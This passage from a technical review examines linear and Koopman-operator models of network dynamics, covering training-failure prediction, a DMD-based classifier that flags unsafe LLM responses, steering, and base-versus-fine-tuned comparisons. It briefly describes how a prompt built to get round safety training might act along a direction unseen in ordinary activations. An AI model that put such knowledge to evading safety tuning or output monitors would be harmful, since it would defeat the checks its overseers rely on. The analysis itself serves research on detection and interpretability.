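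Koopman spectra have a longer history on ordinary recurrent networks. In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) fitted one matrix to the states of a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Earlier research had found that similar networks keep a running score along a line of resting states, which suggests one long-lasting direction. Naiman and Azencot found four eigenvalues with magnitude above 0.99, concluded that the states occupy more than one dimension, and linked the four corresponding directions to positive and negative words.

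Padding could explain part of the disagreement. They padded the reviews with zeros to 1,000 steps, although fewer than 2 per cent of reviews in the collection had more than 800 words. A network's state may settle while it reads the zeros, and the example with the resting value of 4 shows how settled states can push an eigenvalue towards 1. Repeating the fit on only the actual words, after subtracting the mean state, would show how many of the four eigenvalues remain.

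## What the results can add to interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network produces its output. A fitted rule could help them diagnose problems in a model, predict what an intervention will do, or determine whether two models compute in the same way. The evidence is strongest for predicting the effects of interventions and weakest for comparing models.

### Predicting which training runs will fail

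Training sometimes fails because the loss or the gradients blow up. Kim and colleagues, who fit a separate matrix to each layer, try to predict such failures before training starts:

1. Run inputs through the network while its weights are still random, and record about 2,000 pairs of streams before and after each layer.
2. Whiten both sets of streams using the covariance of the earlier set, then fit a matrix by least squares.
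3. Compute the near-unit mass, which is the share of eigenvalues with a size between 0.90 and 1.05.

A high near-unit mass is a warning sign. Kim and colleagues reason that layers with near-unit eigenvalues provide little damping, so noise from large training steps can persist through the network.

They tested this on 214 training runs in which small transformers learned to recall the value for a given key. A run counted as failed if its loss ever exceeded 50 or its gradient norm exceeded 500. The near-unit mass had an AUROC of 0.995, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. The best gradient-based or loss-based baseline, the number of loss spikes in the first 500 steps, reached 0.758, and the gradient norm at the start reached 0.621.

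These baselines omit the most obvious predictor, which is whether the network has normalisation layers:

| Normalisation | Runs | Failed runs | Near-unit mass | Share of eigenvalues above 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 81 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Post-LN | 69 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Pre-LN | 25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| RMSNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| SubLN | 12 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| DeepNorm | 12 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

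Predicting that every network without normalisation will fail and the rest will succeed gives an AUROC of 0.989, which is within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the near-unit mass's AUROC (0.986 to 1.000). The test therefore doesn't show that the eigenvalues help predict failure once the architecture is known. A better test would be to use them to predict which runs fail among networks with the same normalisation.

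DeepNorm's results also fit the proposed explanation poorly. All of its eigenvalues were above 1.05, yet none of its runs failed. If weak damping causes failure, eigenvalues that large should be even worse, because they amplify noise. Kim and colleagues offer several reasons for such mismatches, including the effect of whitening and the limits of a linear fit. Another reason is that the eigenvalues describe how activations pass through untrained layers, whereas training failure depends on how the weights change.

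They also acknowledge an exception for methods such as Fixup and ReZero, which start each layer's update at zero. Every eigenvalue is initially close to 1, but training is often stable. The score becomes informative in these networks only after some training.

The near-unit mass is not a probability of failure either. It averaged 0.66 for the Post-LN networks, but none of their 69 runs failed. When Kim and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities, the expected calibration error was 0.283, so predicted and observed failure rates differed by about 28 percentage points on average. In the version published in August 2026, they call the measure a risk score and recommend calibrating it on separate runs if probabilities are needed.

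### Changing the eigenvalues during training

Kim and colleagues also tried to prevent failures by adding a penalty to the training loss. One part of the penalty discourages eigenvalues above 1.05, and the other pushes the near-unit mass towards a target between 0.3 and 0.5. They tested it on networks without normalisation at high learning rates, with 24 runs per method. The alternative penalties in this table required about the same amount of extra computation:

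| Addition to training | Failed runs out of 24 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Penalty on the size of the residuals | 13 |
| Penalty on the variance of activations | 12 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian | 11 |
| Near-unit target only | 10 |
| Penalty on eigenvalues above 1.05 only | 8 |
| Both spectral parts | 3 |

The full penalty cut the failure rate from 66.7 to 12.5 per cent. This is better evidence for the role of the eigenvalues than the prediction result, because Kim and colleagues changed the eigenvalues and saw the outcome change. The full penalty also did better than the Jacobian penalty (p ≈ 0.02, Fisher's exact test). The evidence that both spectral parts are necessary is weaker, since the difference between 3 and 8 failures has a p-value of about 0.17.

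Few developers would train a transformer without normalisation, but the method also helped in Pre-LN language models, which are more common. Across three model sizes trained on real text, failures fell from 11 of 72 runs to 3 of 72. Kim and colleagues still advise against using the penalty for standard designs at conservative learning rates.

The result is useful for engineering, but it doesn't explain what a trained model computes.

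### Classifying unsafe responses

A different kind of diagnosis looks for harmful output. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, extend the method that Akrout and Wilson used to detect hallucinations. A separate embedding model turns each token of a conversation into a vector. They then fit four operators that predict the next vector from the current one, for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses. To classify a new conversation, they compute

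score = (total error of the unsafe operators) − (total error of the safe operators)

where each total is the square root of the summed squared errors over the prompt and the response. A score below a chosen threshold means "unsafe".

They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that the classifier flags. On the Aegis safety benchmark, the best F1 was 77.0 per cent, for responses of at least 150 tokens, and 74 per cent for responses of all lengths. They cite 86.8 per cent for a language model fine-tuned on the same benchmark. Their method learns from examples of the task, because they fit the operators to text labelled safe or unsafe, although they describe it as needing no task-specific training.

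On another benchmark, BeaverTails, F1 rose from 80.0 per cent for all responses to 86.7 per cent for those of at least 150 tokens. Akrout and colleagues take this as a sign that longer trajectories contain richer dynamical information. But the published recall and accuracy imply that about 55 per cent of all responses were unsafe, compared with about 67 per cent of the long ones. Flagging every response as unsafe would therefore give an F1 of about 71 per cent on the full set and 80 per cent on the long responses. The method's advantage over that rule shrank from about 9 points to 7.

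The classifier may not depend on dynamics. Suppose every vector in safe texts is (1, 0) and every vector in unsafe texts is (0, 1). The operator fitted to safe texts keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, and the other operator does the reverse. Comparing the two operators' errors separates the texts perfectly, even though the vectors never change within a text and token order is irrelevant. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that something similar can happen with real text. In its plots of averaged final-layer states, which ignore token order, unsafe responses to a prompt mostly occupy different regions from safe ones.

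Akrout and colleagues could test this by shuffling the tokens' vectors before fitting and classifying. Even if shuffling lowered performance, the operators would still describe the text, not the model that wrote it, as in Akrout's earlier work.

### Predicting the effect of steering

Steering means adding a vector to a model's residual stream to change its output. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) examines whether a small linear model can predict how much adding the vector at a given layer changes the final stream.

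The experiments used ten tasks, each sorting texts into two classes. Four concern the sentiment of reviews, and the rest cover toxicity, irony, hate speech, offensive language, yes-or-no questions and whether one sentence follows from another. At each layer, the steering direction v is the difference between the two classes' average streams at the last token, scaled to length 1.

For each prompt, they computed how a small change to the last token's stream passes through the next layer, while keeping the other tokens' streams at their recorded values. This avoids the problem in Fernando and Guitchounts's Jacobians, which left out the other tokens. They then reduced each layer's Jacobian to 32 directions, namely the steering direction and 31 others that a nudge along it tends to excite. With A(k) for the reduced matrix of layer k and c for the steering direction after the last layer, the predicted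 effect of a nudge before layer k is

g(k) = cᵀ A(L−1) … A(k+1) A(k) v(k)

This formula multiplies a different matrix for each layer, so it doesn't assume that the layers share a rule.

They checked the predictions by adding and subtracting a tenth of v at each layer on held-out prompts and measuring the change in the final stream along c. In GPT-2-large, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects across layers was 0.99 or 1.00 in every task shown. The best layer for steering varied between tasks. In some tasks the effect rose almost steadily with depth, while in others it peaked or levelled off across a range of layers.

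This is stronger evidence than a correlation between recorded activations, because each measurement shows the effect of a deliberate change. For example, a test like this would have revealed the error in the running-average recurrence from the section on token positions, which fitted the recorded states perfectly but predicted the wrong effect of a change.

Part of the agreement is guaranteed, however. The last token can't affect earlier ones, so keeping their streams fixed introduces no error. With full-sized Jacobians and a tiny nudge, the formula is the chain rule and must be correct for that prompt. The experiment therefore tests whether 32 directions are enough, whether a nudge of 0.1 is small enough, and whether effects averaged over one set of prompts carry over to another. These findings are worthwhile, but the 32 directions suit one steering vector and may not capture everything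 else the layers do.

Rank correlation is also a lenient measure. If the true effect rises steadily with depth, predicting that later layers have more effect gives a perfect score of 1. The measure depends only on order, so predictions that are all double the true values would score 1 too.

Nettasinghe and Joseph then used the predictions to spread steering across layers. Suppose a unit nudge has an effect of 3 at one layer and 1 at another, and the target is a total effect of 10. Nudges of 3 and 1 reach the target with an energy of 10, where energy is the sum of the squared nudges. Equal nudges of 2.5 need 12.5, and using only the weaker layer needs 100. In every comparison on GPT-2-large, the schedule based on the predictions used the least energy or tied for the least. Equal nudges at all layers often needed two to five times as much.

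This shows that the predictions are useful, but not that the reduced model is necessary. One backward pass through the full network gives the effect of a tiny nudge at each layer, and the same formula can turn those effects into a schedule. The measured outcome was also a shift in the final stream, not a change in the text the model writes.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples closer to generated text. In one, it takes a linear operator computed at a middle layer for the prompt "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of "Here is a painting of the", and adds the scaled result to that layer's activations. The model's continuation is then about the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that an operator computed for one prompt can influence the continuation of another, although a few examples can't show how reliably.

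### Whether larger models are easier to approximate

Nettasinghe and Joseph's most surprising claim is that the small linear model works better in larger networks. They kept it at 32 directions and averaged over the ten tasks:

| Model | Mean rank correlation | Mean ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Most of the improvement comes from the last step, and some tasks were already highly predictable in the smaller models. Three models from one family are not enough to establish a scaling law.

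Kim and colleagues report the opposite trend. They divide the error of each layer's linear fit by the error of predicting no change, a comparison that Kayal and Dashti did not break down by layer. In LLaMA-2-7B this ratio rose from 0.45 in early layers to 0.72 in late ones. They also say the ratio increases with model size, but their tables don't consistently support this. It was slightly lower in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 than in the 124-million-parameter one at every stage of depth.

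Their sample is also too small. Their 32 short prompts were either four prompts repeated eight times or eight repeated four times, with at most 64 tokens each. That gives at most 512 distinct states, which a full-width matrix could normally fit perfectly in a model with 768 or more numbers per stream. The errors therefore probably come more from restrictions on the fit, such as a reduced rank, than from nonlinearity in the layers.

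Both trends could still hold with better data, because the two papers measure different things. Nettasinghe and Joseph approximate the response to small changes around each prompt, whereas Kim and colleagues look for one matrix that works across prompts. A layer can respond linearly near every prompt and still need a different matrix for each.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Developers often fine-tune a base model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. It would be useful to know whether this changes how the model computes or only adjusts its output. Several existing tools address parts of this question:

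| Tool | What it can show about the two models |
|---|---|
| CKA | At which layers their activations differ in overall shape |
| Model stitching (joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, usually through a small trained layer) | Whether one model's late layers can use the other's activations |
| Shared sparse features | Which learned features are common to both, and which appear in only one |
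| Circuit analysis | Which attention heads and other components produce a chosen behaviour |
| Distance between rules | Whether the same change to the stream has different later effects |

A distance between rules could detect differences that comparing activations on ordinary prompts would miss. Suppose the stream contains two numbers. Both models treat the first in the same way, and the second is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Each layer of the base model halves the second number, while each layer of the fine-tuned model doubles it. The activations on ordinary prompts are identical, so CKA gives a perfect match, the stitched model works, and the sparse features are the same. But if the second number is changed from 0 to 1, three layers later it is 0.125 in the base model and 8 in the fine-tuned one. If a prompt designed to get round safety training changed the second number, the two models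 could behave very differently.

DSA would also miss this difference if it used only the ordinary recordings, because the second number never changes in them. To detect it, the experimenter has to compute Jacobians or disturb the streams.

Circuit analysis also relies on interventions, but it usually starts from a particular behaviour. For example, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traces how models make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning caused only modest and inconsistent changes in how similar the circuits were across languages. This suggests that languages still share grammar circuits after tuning, but it doesn't show whether tuning changed other behaviours, such as refusals. A distance between Jacobians covers every direction in the stream, and no one has to choose a behaviour first.

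Rules are also easiest to compare between a fine-tuned model and its base. The two normally have the same depth, width and tokens, and their coordinates probably still correspond because fine-tuning starts from the base's weights. An experimenter can therefore use the same observables for both models and subtract the matrices without searching for a rotation. Using the same observables would remove the mismatch to which *Intrinsic Structure* attributes its failure to match copies of Pythia.

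No published study appears to have compared a fine-tuned language model with its base model in this way. *ReLaX* comes closest, by tracking the spread of eigenvalue sizes during reinforcement learning. *KoopSTD* compared GPT-2 models of different sizes.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that models can reach the same answer by different paths. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks how the probabilities of possible final answers change as a model reasons, by sampling many continuations from partial solutions. It covers sixteen base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained models on four sets of questions. Accuracy alone did not show how the models came to succeed or fail. This supports comparing trajectories, although the trajectories in this study are of answer probabilities, not hidden states.

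### From a distance to a mechanism

The main objection to comparing rules is that a distance doesn't locate a mechanism. If two models differ by 0.3 at layer 20, we still don't know which attention heads changed, what information they use or which behaviour depends on them. Dhor and Chen themselves call the spectrum a fingerprint, "not a legible decomposition", and their modes did not isolate the known heads for indirect-object identification.

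Comparing two models' Jacobian matrices directly can reveal differences that comparing their spectra misses. Suppose one layer's Jacobian has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5) in the base model, and rows (0.9, 0) and (0.4, 0.5) in the fine-tuned model. The eigenvalues are the same, so comparing spectra finds no difference. Subtracting the matrices leaves one nonzero entry, 0.4, which shows that the first direction now affects the second. In a real model, the leading singular vectors of the difference would give the directions in which the two layers' responses differ most.

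To turn this into an explanation, an experimenter would need to find the components responsible and work out what the directions represent. They could replace the base model's attention heads and feedforward networks with their fine-tuned versions, one at a time, to see which replacements reproduce the difference. Sparse features could help interpret the directions, although these features can vary considerably between training seeds. The experimenter would then nudge both models along the chosen direction on new prompts and check whether their behaviour differs as predicted.

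The comparison also needs a control, because any further training changes the weights. Researchers could fine-tune the same base model several times with different random seeds, and again on text unrelated to the behaviour of interest. A difference that appears in every run on relevant text, but not in the runs on unrelated text, would be a good place to start a circuit analysis.
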